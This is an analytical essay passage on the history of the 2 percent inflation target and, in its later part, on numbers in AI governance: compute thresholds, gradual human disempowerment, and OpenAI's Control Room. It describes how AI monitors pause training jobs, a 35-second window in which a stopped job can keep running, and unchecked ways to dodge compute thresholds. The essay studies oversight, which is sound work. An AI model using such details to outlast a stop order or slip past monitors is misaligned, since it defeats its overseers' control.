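The survey then asked them to imagine that their central bank had never had an inflation target and was now choosing its first. Support for the current number fell to 42 percent. The table covers the 382 people whose answers to the two questions can be compared, so its figures differ slightly:

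| Preferred target | In the real situation | With no history of targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the current one | 15.4 percent | 18.8 percent |
| The current one | 53.4 percent | 41.4 percent |
| Higher than the current one | 31.2 percent | 39.8 percent |

More than a fifth of the support for the current target therefore seems to come from its already being the target. That effect is sizeable, but smaller than people who complain about a locked-in Fed suggest, since four in ten would have picked the same number again.

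Some of those four in ten may still have been following convention. The question set aside only one central bank's history, so an economist who thought a country should match its neighbours would have answered 2 percent both times. Respondents had also just given their preferred number in the real situation and may have repeated it to be consistent. For both reasons, the 12-point drop could understate entrenchment. But some of the drop may be noise. Ambrocio and colleagues compared people's preferred targets with their later answers on whether the benefits of a higher target would outweigh the costs, and found that 31 of 416 people had given answers that are hard to reconcile.

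Only about one in ten of those invited to take the survey replied, and people with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to do so. About 95 percent of respondents had worked in universities, and academics do not have to face a parliamentary committee after a failed change. The survey also does not measure the habits of the firms, unions and bondholders whose contracts assume 2 percent inflation.

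The answers about credibility fit the main result well. Respondents rated how a higher target would affect their central bank's credibility, on a scale from −2 (decrease) to 2 (increase). Those who thought the benefits of a higher target would outweigh the costs averaged 0.00, and everyone else averaged −0.87. The two groups differed more on credibility than on unemployment, inflation volatility or any other effect listed. Some respondents may have decided that they disliked a higher target first and settled on credibility as the reason afterwards.

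Doubts about reaching a higher target seem to have mattered less. About 46 percent thought their central bank was unlikely to hit its existing target within three years, against 30 percent who thought it likely, but the pessimists were no less willing to support a higher one. Ambrocio and colleagues note that opposite effects could have cancelled out. Doubt may have put some pessimists off a higher target, while others may have wanted one because they hoped it would raise inflation.

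The survey also asked what should happen to the target if the neutral real rate fell permanently by 1 percentage point. Andrade and colleagues had calculated that the target should then rise by about a point. Only 25 percent of respondents would raise it at all, 34 percent would leave it unchanged, 16 percent would lower it and the rest had no opinion. Most of these economists therefore did not support a higher target even after a permanent change in the economy of the kind that the 2017 letter relied on.

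### New strategies around the old number

The Fed began a review of its strategy in 2019. Its vice chair, Richard Clarida, said early that year that the review would take the 2 percent goal as given, so it did not consider the question in the economists' letter. In August 2020 the Fed adopted average inflation targeting. After a period of inflation below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. For example, two years at 1.5 percent followed by two years at 2.5 percent would average 2 percent.

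This was a mild version of the promise that Kiley and Roberts had tested. Ambrocio and colleagues describe it as working in both directions, but in its statement the Fed promised only to make up for inflation that had been too low. The Fed also did not specify how many years the average covered or how far above 2 percent inflation could go. This vagueness made the promise easier to keep but harder to rely on. A household survey that Ambrocio and colleagues cite found very little sign that the announcement changed what ordinary Americans expected.

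The European Central Bank finished its own review in July 2021 and replaced its target of "below, but close to, 2%" with 2 percent. It said it would treat inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it. Ambrocio and colleagues count this as a slight increase in the target. If the old wording meant 1.8 or 1.9 percent, the increase was only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, too little to give the bank much more room to cut rates.

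Norway instead lowered its target, from 2.5 percent to 2 percent, in March 2018. Its government had chosen 2.5 percent in 2001, half a point above the common number, because it was about to spend more of the country's oil revenue and expected this to push up Norwegian prices and wages relative to those abroad. In 2018 the government said that this adjustment was largely over and that other countries aimed for 2 percent. The central bank's policy rate was then 0.5 percent, so by the reasoning of Ball and the IMF economists, it was a bad time to give up half a point of room to cut rates.

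If any change to a target made people doubt all future targets, Norway's decision should have damaged confidence in its new one, and it is hard to find evidence that it did. But Norway's change was only a quarter of the size of the one Ball wanted. It also lowered the target, and people who worry about a central bank's credibility usually worry that it will allow too much inflation. And it brought Norway into line with other countries, so it gave people no reason to expect another change.

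New Zealand in 2002, Britain in 2003, Japan in 2013, Norway in 2018 and the ECB in 2021 all changed their inflation targets, some up and some down, and all ended at 2 percent. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the main cost lies in leaving the common number rather than in making any change, which should have led to fewer of these moves. The pattern could also arise if 2 percent were the best rate, though economic models give little reason to think so. No rich country has yet left 2 percent for a higher target, so economists can only guess how much that would cost.

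## 2021 to 2026: the target during and after the surge in inflation

Central banks spent the 2010s trying to raise inflation to 2 percent, but from 2021 they had to lower it to that level. Demand recovered from the pandemic faster than factories and shipping did, and in 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the price of energy and grain. Ball and the IMF economists had asked central banks to raise inflation on purpose by adopting a higher target. A bank that moved its target to 3 percent after 2021 would instead be accepting inflation it had failed to prevent.

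The surge removed one old objection to a higher target, that central banks might be unable to produce 3 percent inflation. It also increased the worry about credibility, because a bank would now be raising its target while missing the old one.

### What the surge tested

| | Target | Peak in consumer price inflation | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 percent | 9.1 percent | June 2022 |
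| Canada | 2 percent | 8.1 percent | June 2022 |
| New Zealand | 1 to 3 percent | 7.3 percent | mid-2022 |
| Euro area | 2 percent | 10.6 percent | October 2022 |
| Britain | 2 percent | 11.1 percent | October 2022 |
| Australia | 2 to 3 percent | 7.8 percent | late 2022 |
| Japan | 2 percent | 4.3 percent | January 2023 |

The level of the target made little visible difference to how high inflation rose. Australia's target is half a point higher than most, but its inflation peaked lower than Britain's. India aims for 4 percent, and its inflation peaked at 7.8 percent, below the American peak. Energy supplies, food prices and government spending during the pandemic probably explain far more of the variation between countries.

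Long-run expectations moved much less than inflation did. In New Zealand they stayed close to 2 percent. In the University of Michigan's survey, American households' typical forecast for the next five to ten years rose only to about 3 percent in 2022. That forecast was nearly 10 percent in early 1980, when the Federal Reserve had no numerical target. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, gives the target much of the credit. In a speech covered in MPA's *Bank of Canada to hold inflation target at 2% in 2026*, he said the target's credibility helped to anchor Canadians' long-term expectations, and Dubey (2025) quotes him saying that people's familiarity with the number also helped.

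A central bank governor benefits if people accept that explanation, and 1980 differs from 2022 in other ways. By 1980 Americans had lived with high inflation for most of a decade, whereas Canada's inflation had averaged close to 2 percent for 25 years before the pandemic. Central banks also acted this time, with the Fed raising its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent by July 2023. People may have expected low inflation because of that record and those rate rises, and a 3 percent target with the same history might have worked just as well. The surge is therefore decent evidence for setting a numerical target and sticking to it, but much weaker evidence that the target should be 2 percent.

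The public was unhappy even though expectations stayed anchored, partly because an inflation target covers how fast prices rise, not how far they have already risen. After a year of 8 percent inflation, a central bank with a 2 percent target aims for 2 percent the next year, and the extra 6 percent stays in prices permanently, so a nurse whose pay has not caught up is still poorer after the bank has met its target.

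### Blanchard tries again

In November 2022, with American inflation still above 7 percent, Olivier Blanchard proposed an inflation target of 3 percent in the *Financial Times*, lower than the 4 percent he had asked about in 2010. He still thought central banks needed more room to cut interest rates, but he also took account of research on attention, which suggested that people would keep ignoring inflation at 3 percent but might not at 4.

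He also predicted that once inflation fell to about 3 percent, there would be a fierce argument over whether lowering it by the last percentage point was worth the lost output. He doubted that central banks would officially change their targets, but thought they might tolerate inflation above target for some time.

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, responded to the general idea at a press conference the next month. He said the Fed was not considering a new goal and would not consider one under any circumstances, though it might be a project for the longer run. His reply was about timing and did not address Blanchard's reasoning about the right number. Most replies since haven't addressed it either.

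The first part of the disinflation did less economic harm than many economists had feared. On the Fed's preferred index, inflation fell below 3 percent by the end of 2023, while unemployment stayed under 4 percent. Some of the improvement came from supply chains recovering, so it is a poor guide to how much harm removing the last percentage point would do. Inflation has been slow to fall that last point, and Beckworth (2026), in *Time to Give Up on the 2% Inflation Target?*, dates the stall to about three years ago. Blanchard's forecast has held up rather well, except that the Fed describes its six years above target as a failure to be corrected and has never said it was tolerating them.

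The lower bound still limits how far central banks can cut rates in a recession, though higher interest rates have made it feel remote. In late November 2026 the policy rate was just under 4 percent in the United States, 2.75 percent in New Zealand, 2.5 percent in Canada and 1.25 percent in Japan. None of these rates leaves room for the cut of nearly 5 percentage points that the Fed made in an average recession before 2007.

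### Reviews that left the number out

The Fed reviewed its strategy again in 2025. It had announced in November 2024, before the work started, that it would keep the 2 percent goal and that the review would not focus on it. The revised strategy, published in August 2025, kept the goal but dropped the 2020 promise to make up for periods of low inflation. That promise had suited a world in which inflation was always too low, and critics blamed it for the Fed's slow response to inflation in 2021.

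The European Central Bank finished assessing its strategy in June 2025. It confirmed its 2 percent target and said it would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting misses in either direction. Its 2021 strategy had focused mostly on inflation that was too low.

Inflation in the euro area was then almost exactly 2 percent. Many people hold, as Powell hinted, that a central bank should return to its target before discussing a different one. The ECB had done so and could have chosen 3 percent without appearing to excuse a failure, but it didn't take up the question. Canada had done the same a few months earlier. Raising the target while inflation is above it looks like surrender, and once inflation is back at 2 percent, few people see a reason to change the target. Postponing the discussion is sensible each time, but a date for it may never be set.

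### Canada asks everything else

Canada has reviewed its inflation target about every five years, so it is the best place to look for a review that might have changed the number. The government and the Bank of Canada have renewed the target eight times since 1991, each time at 2 percent.

Murray, the former deputy governor, gives three reasons for holding reviews even when they change nothing. First, they make the bank answerable to the public. Second, they are more believable than a promise to settle the matter forever, and because they are scheduled, they cause little alarm. Third, they involve outsiders and give the bank's researchers a deadline. He adds that a government that has signed the agreement has less scope to interfere later. By law, the government can issue the bank a public directive, which would presumably force the governor to resign, but it has never done so.

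He also says that until about 2011 the bank was asking whether to lower its target, and that it didn't ask whether to raise it until 2016. One reason it didn't raise the target was that many officials had always thought something below 2 percent would have been better, so staying at 2 already felt like an increase.

The question had reversed, but the answer was the same. The reason seems to be that whoever wants a change has to prove the case, and nobody can prove a case about half a point of inflation, rather than that 2 percent sits sensibly between two errors. By Murray's account, the main reason for keeping the number was that the economy had done well with it, but Australia had also done well with 2.5 percent. Good results show that a target is tolerable and that the central bank can hit it, but not that a neighbouring number would have done worse, because the country never tried one.

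Murray knows of no case in 25 years in which the government stopped the bank from making a change the bank was convinced would help, so political obstruction does not explain the outcome. The bank did the research and proposed what it thought fit, but it never proposed a different number.

Canada renewed its inflation-targeting framework in December 2021, months before the framework's worst test, when inflation peaked at 8.1 percent. In the Bank of Canada's *Building on success* (2021), Macklem said the framework had kept inflation low and predictable for decades and had coped with crises, including the pandemic.

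The Bank of Canada decided not to reconsider its 2 percent target for the 2026 renewal. "Now is not the time to question the anchor," Macklem said in February 2025, when American tariffs threatened Canada's exports. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), it was the first time since 1995 that the bank had ruled out the question in advance. In the same speech, which the BIS reprinted, Macklem called the five-yearly renewal a strength because it lets the bank consider whether its framework is still the best one. That fits awkwardly with excluding the target from review, which he defended by saying the bank should spend its effort on more pressing problems. The bank listed three questions it would study instead: how to respond to supply shocks, how to measure core inflation, and how monetary policy affects housing.

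The bank then consulted ordinary Canadians across the country, as well as private-sector economists, think tanks and consumer advocates. In June 2026 it reported strong public support for the target, according to The Canadian Press' *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026).

Some of what people told the bank is hard to reconcile with that headline. Participants in the community meetings did not want prices to rise any further, which, taken literally, means zero inflation. They also saw higher interest rates as adding to the cost of living, though the bank raises rates to keep inflation down. Many felt that the consumer price index did not reflect their own shopping, and the bank conceded that this had reduced trust in the index and so in the bank. People seem to have supported stable prices and predictable interest rates, and to have associated both with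 the familiar 2 percent figure. That support is useful to a central bank, but it is little evidence of whether they would have objected to a target of 1.5 or 2.5 percent.

The Canadian government and the Bank of Canada announced the renewal on 5 November 2026. The target will remain 2 percent, the midpoint of a range of 1 to 3 percent, until the end of 2031. In their joint statement (Bank of Canada, 2026), they explain in general terms that low, stable and predictable inflation protects Canadians from large increases in the cost of living. According to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026), officials expect the target to keep guiding policy through changes such as the rise of artificial intelligence and demographic shifts. Inflation had reached 3.1 percent in September, just above the range, and a week before the announcement the bank had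 raised its policy rate for the first time in more than three years.

Macklem defended the decision and presented the target as a trusted anchor in a speech on 24 November, the Bank of Canada's *Canada’s monetary policy framework* (2026). The bank called the past five years the biggest test yet of its approach and said the framework had performed well, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Canada renews inflation target under five-year framework* (2026). The bank also released its research and a public dashboard of inflation indicators, which may ease the distrust of the index.

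### A range for the Federal Reserve?

The nearest thing to an official American proposal came from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in December 2025. He said on a podcast that once inflation was back at 2 percent, the country could discuss replacing the single number with a range. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Sees Room for a Future Revamp of the Fed’s 2% Target* (2025) gives his two examples, 1.5 to 2.5 percent and 1 to 3 percent. InvestmentNews' *Bessent sees room for a future revamp of the Fed’s 2% target* (2025) reports that he insisted credibility had to come first.

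Both ranges center on 2 percent, so Bessent was not asking for higher average inflation. He thought it "absurd" to claim accuracy to a decimal point. The Daily Economy's *Should the Fed Abandon Its 2 Percent Target for an Inflation Range?* replied that a range would make the Fed less clearly accountable when inflation had already strained public trust. Canada and New Zealand have used 1 to 3 percent for decades without losing much accountability, but their central banks say they aim for the middle.

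A year later his condition looked further from being met. On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised its policy rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, put inflation at about 3.6 percent, above even the wider range. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) also shows that prices excluding food and energy had risen by about 3.2 percent on the Fed's chosen index but only 2.4 percent on the consumer price index, which normally shows the higher rate. The difference of 0.8 points is nearly as large as the change that advocates of a 3 percent target want, so in 2026 the choice of index mattered almost as much as the choice of target number.

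Warsh has opened much else to question. In June he launched a review that could reshape how the Fed decides and communicates, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026). InvestingLive's *Fed Chair Warsh* (2026) lists the inflation framework as the subject of one of the review's task forces. In October he announced that the Fed would devote one of its eight meetings in 2027, and probably two in 2028, entirely to strategy and "thinking anew about big questions". Those meetings could in principle take up the target. But in the same statement, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript for 28 October, he restated the 2 percent goal and said inflation had been above it for close to six years.

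### Ackman and Beckworth

On 22 November 2026 Bill Ackman, who runs the hedge fund Pershing Square, wrote on X that the Fed's 2 percent inflation target was "misguided" and that 3 percent was more realistic. About 3.8 million people had viewed the post by the next evening, according to *Bill Ackman Says the Fed Is "About to Make Another Mistake"* (Ehsan, 2026). Ackman argued that military spending, tariffs, the retreat from global trade, and investment in AI and the energy to run it had changed the world since the Fed chose its target. He thought that raising rates to force inflation down to 2 percent would cause a recession. He said credit was already tight and gave the example of SpaceX, which had just paid 8.259 percent on a secured loan after borrowing unsecured at less than 6 percent around the time it went public.

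His worry about the cost has some support. The investment firm Apollo estimated that the Fed would have to raise its rate by about 2.75 percentage points, to 6.75 percent by the end of 2027, to get consumer price inflation down to 2 percent (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Ackman says the U.S. economy could be headed for another recession*). The Fed's target uses a different price index, so the figure is only a rough guide. Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, argued that the Fed cannot affect oil prices and can do little about demand for AI equipment, so to offset them it would have to push the rest of the economy close to recession.

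But Ackman's list of changes does not really support a permanently higher target. Tariffs and expensive energy raise prices for a while, and the usual advice is to let the increase pass through and return to 2 percent slowly. Heavy investment in defence and AI is more lasting, but it increases demand for borrowed money, which tends to raise the neutral real interest rate. By the logic of Andrade and colleagues, the best target should then fall. Ackman's strongest argument, which he did not make, would be that if energy and computer chips have to become much more expensive relative to other things, some other prices and wages have to fall in real terms, and they do that more easily when inflation is a bit higher.

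David Beckworth, an economist who writes about monetary policy, answered on 4 December. He offered a better argument for 3 percent than Ackman's, that higher inflation could help finance the large budget deficits expected over the next decade. He rejected it because lenders who expect more inflation charge more interest, and would add a premium for a central bank they trust less.

Beckworth's first argument against raising the target is the familiar one that people who saw the Fed abandon 2 percent when it became inconvenient would not take 3 percent seriously. New Zealand's increase in 2002 is a partial counterexample, because long-run inflation expectations stayed within the target range afterwards. But inflation had been within the old range at the time, so nobody could accuse the government of raising the target to hide a miss, as they could accuse the Fed. Pringle writes that in the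 summer of 2026, investors who sensed weakness in the Fed's commitment raised their long-term inflation expectations, and borrowing costs rose too.

He then argues that the Fed is closer to returning inflation to target than it looks. Bond prices and professional forecasts both imply inflation near target over the five years that start five years from now. If people already expect 2 percent in the long run, the Fed should be able to reach it with a few rate rises and little lost output. This is hard to reconcile with Apollo's estimate, and the three-year stall is evidence against it, since expectations were anchored throughout and inflation still did not come down. A supporter of a 3 percent target could also use his argument to claim that expectations that have survived six years of misses might survive one well-explained change.

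The third argument is about voters. Beckworth cites two studies which found that American counties where prices had outpaced earnings swung further towards Donald Trump between 2020 and 2024, and a November 2026 Gallup poll in which inflation ranked second among the country's problems. He also cites research on public attention to inflation, the kind that led Blanchard to prefer a target of 3 percent to one of 4. But a central bank that aims for 3 percent will be above it about half the time, so the public would keep noticing inflation. This argument bears more directly on the number itself than the other two do, and it would apply even to a country that had never had a target.

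After the October meeting, Warsh had already ruled out raising the target, saying there was no soft inflation target. When Ehsan wrote, investors put the chance of another rate rise on 9 December at about 96 percent.

### Which way other targets are moving

In September 2026, Hungary's central bank decided to lower its inflation target from 3 percent to 2.5 percent from January 2028, keeping the band of 1 percentage point on either side. The timing was ambitious, because Hungarian inflation had passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest in the European Union.

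Xinhua's *Hungary's central bank to lower medium-term inflation target to 2.5 pct* (2026) gives the bank's three reasons: its target was higher than those of the euro area and the region, a lower one would help Hungary qualify for the euro, and the economy had converged far enough to allow it. Convergence matters because a country that is catching up tends to have somewhat higher inflation, and needs less of it as the gap closes. A haircut costs less in Budapest than in Vienna, for example, but as Hungarian wages catch up, haircuts and other local services become more expensive even if the price of imported goods stays flat. The other two reasons are about matching other countries, and would have supported a different target if the euro area had aimed for 3 percent.

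Several larger countries have also changed their targets since the surge:

| Country | Old target | New target | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3 percent, plus or minus 1 | 2.5 percent, plus or minus 1 | 2024 |
| Brazil | 3.25 percent | 3 percent | 2024 |
| China | about 3 percent | about 2 percent | 2025 |
| South Africa | 3 to 6 percent | 3 percent, plus or minus 1 | November 2025 |
| Hungary | 3 percent | 2.5 percent | January 2028 |

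All five lowered their targets towards 2 percent, but only China reached it. China's figure is a yearly government goal, and inflation was already close to zero when the government lowered it, so the change brought the goal closer to actual inflation. The other four lowered theirs to 2.5 or 3 percent. Countries with a history of high inflation usually lower their targets in steps, as Canada did in 1991, and the early steps don't show whether the final target will be 2 percent or 3.

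The calls to go up have come from Blanchard, Ackman and New Zealand's Alliance party, none of whom sets a target.

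## Numbers in AI rules and company policies, 2023 to 2026

AI law and company policy contain few numbers compared with monetary policy. The numbers most established in law are thresholds for the amount of computing used to train an AI model, which determine whether the model is regulated. A smaller group, mostly from companies, measures how far people still direct or check AI systems, or can stop them. Nearly all of these measures describe current practice, and almost none commits anyone to maintaining it.

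### Why people want to measure human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human control in which no AI system escapes and nobody decides to hand over power. Many other warnings about AI describe a sudden event in which a powerful system escapes its makers' control.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. People influence these systems openly when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. A government that relies on income tax needs citizens who work, and a company has to keep its staff from leaving. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes on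 AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

People could lose control to AI without anyone intending it. If a freight company requires a manager to approve every change of route, and a rival charges less by letting an AI system reroute its lorries, the first company will drop the approvals or lose customers. Dropping them makes sense for each firm, but once enough firms have done so, hardly anyone directs the freight industry. A government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on the state for money when it no longer needed them.

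The argument depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that both take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. If progress stalled while people were still needed in many jobs, they would keep much of their leverage.

A slow loss of influence is easy to miss, so Kulveit and colleagues want people to measure it. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For government, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also ask, as a research question, at what thresholds human influence becomes "critically compromised",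 but offer no figures.

They admit that there are few outside standards to measure against, and that it is hard to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis 98 percent of the time may have thought about every case or about none. They also expect limits on AI's influence to work mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

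### The compute thresholds

Legislators meanwhile settled on something easier to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct that prediction. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, or 9 followed by 24 zeros. Training it on a fifth more text would take more than 10^25 operations.

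President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Both thresholds were to apply until the commerce secretary replaced them. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that happened.

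The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

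*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Both estimates were above the European threshold and below the American one, which was ten times higher.

California and New York kept the higher compute threshold. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill whose threshold combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, partly on the grounds that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which also uses 10^26. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has the same compute threshold, in December 2025.

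### Reasons and objections

Heim and Koessler gave the main case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute roughly tracks what a model can do, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. But it is an imperfect guide to risk, so Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter, then test the models above the threshold before deciding what to require of their developers.

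These reasons for counting operations support 10^25 and 10^26 equally well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares possible thresholds with the largest models of the day, which it puts at about 10^25 operations. A threshold above that level covers only future models, whose abilities are hard to predict. One at that level may come too late, because the models it covers could already be dangerous. One below it is the most cautious but burdens developers whose models pose little risk. This reasoning can help a legislator choose between powers of ten, but it is too coarse to favour 10^26 over, say, 4 × 10^25. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American number arbitrary, which seems right.

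The more damaging objection is that a fixed threshold can become too loose and too strict at the same time, as the meaning of the number changes. Better data and training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. If the operations needed halved every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match an earlier one that had taken 10^26, and the 10^26 threshold would miss it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more models above the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable.

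Regulators also have to rely largely on what developers tell them. Most companies do not publish their training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures, or to detect whether a developer has avoided the threshold by splitting up its training or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

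The people who wrote these rules expected the numbers to age, and provided ways to update them:

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change the number | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Commerce secretary | Revoked with its original number |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | European Commission | Apparently unchanged |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | Apparently unchanged |

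The EU's threshold has come under the most pressure. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. Experts and some EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act allows the Commission to raise the threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it, so somebody has to decide each time that it is out of date. Developers who have planned around the old threshold may object to a change.

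Some developers have begun to plan around the compute thresholds set in law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with such laws, depends on them, though its older *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the company's own approach to severe risks, does not.

Proposals for international agreements vary much more than the laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only four give a number. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), at the permissive end, would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and require developers to register those above 10^25.

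None of these numbers measures human control. A bank could let a model below every threshold approve all its loans with nobody checking, while a hospital could have a doctor review every sentence from a model far above the thresholds. The developer of the hospital's model would have stricter legal duties, even though people have more control at the hospital than at the bank.

### Thirty-five seconds and thirty minutes

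A few company figures do concern human control. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can stop the AI models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of a model in training. When they find a problem, they alert staff or, if it looks serious enough, pause the training job themselves. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests access to the model, the computer running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. Because that computer stores permissions briefly, a stopped job can keep running for up to 35 seconds on a permission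 that has since been withdrawn. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all such requests until it is working again.

Thirty-five seconds is the longest delay in the current design. OpenAI aims for an instant stop, but 凤凰网 gives no date for it. Eight days later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) put the 35 seconds in its headline. Readers could easily mistake the figure for a promise, and OpenAI would find it awkward to announce later that stopping a model now took a minute.

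The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. OpenAI has another number for the time before that decision. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, staff should pause an activity if nobody has shown within 30 minutes that a warning about it was false. This is a target because it states what people should do, but it covers only one kind of event at one company. When staff make the decision, the 30 minutes also matter more than the 35 seconds. If staff use the full 30 minutes, an instant stop would shorten the total wait by only about 2 percent.

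### Who writes the code at Google?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI systems that improve themselves, reports that 11.9 percent of code changes involved little human interaction, which is evidently the remainder. The 88 percent figure is also a measurement, not a target, because Google did not promise to keep the share at that level.

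AI meanwhile writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code. Both figures can be true, because an engineer can tell an AI system what to change and correct its first attempt without typing a line. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024, and that human developers review what it writes. People at Google are therefore responsible for about a quarter of the code if one counts writing, most of it if one counts steering, and nearly all of it if one counts reviewing. Anyone setting a target for human control of programming would have to choose one of these measures before choosing a number. The easiest to count is writing, where the human share fell from 75 percent to about 25 percent in about a year and a half.

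OpenAI's figures have a similar problem, because they compare hours of work and do not show who was in charge. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents contributed fewer workdays than people. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up or release a system, and agents did very little high-level planning.

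OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention can mean that a person was supervising closely, or just that the agent got stuck. The share will fall if agents improve, even if people watch them as carefully as before, and it will also fall if people stop watching. The figure is also approximate, because OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

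Companies set targets for automation. OpenAI planned to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, says it has reached that goal, and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, internal Meta documents set a goal for AI agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. These targets give staff a reason to hand more work to AI, and neither company appears to have a target for how much work people should keep.

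The law contains at least one small target for human control. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, two competent people will have to separately confirm certain matches that a system makes from faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on them. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

### Principles without numbers

By early December 2026, no government or company appears to have adopted a human-control target that covers its use of AI as a whole. Several have adopted or proposed principles. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which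 countries would agree on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Neither the code nor the compact seems to include a number. The shutdown principle may not need one, because a model either accepts shutdown or doesn't. But "human oversight" could mean that a person approves every decision or that a person reads a monthly report.

OpenAI has come closest to proposing a shared threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work at each limit before going further. A company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

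OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Like training compute, perplexity would determine when the rules apply. The part that concerns human control is the first safety check, which would examine how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said what level would trigger the check or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

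## What the inflation case implies for a first target for human control of AI

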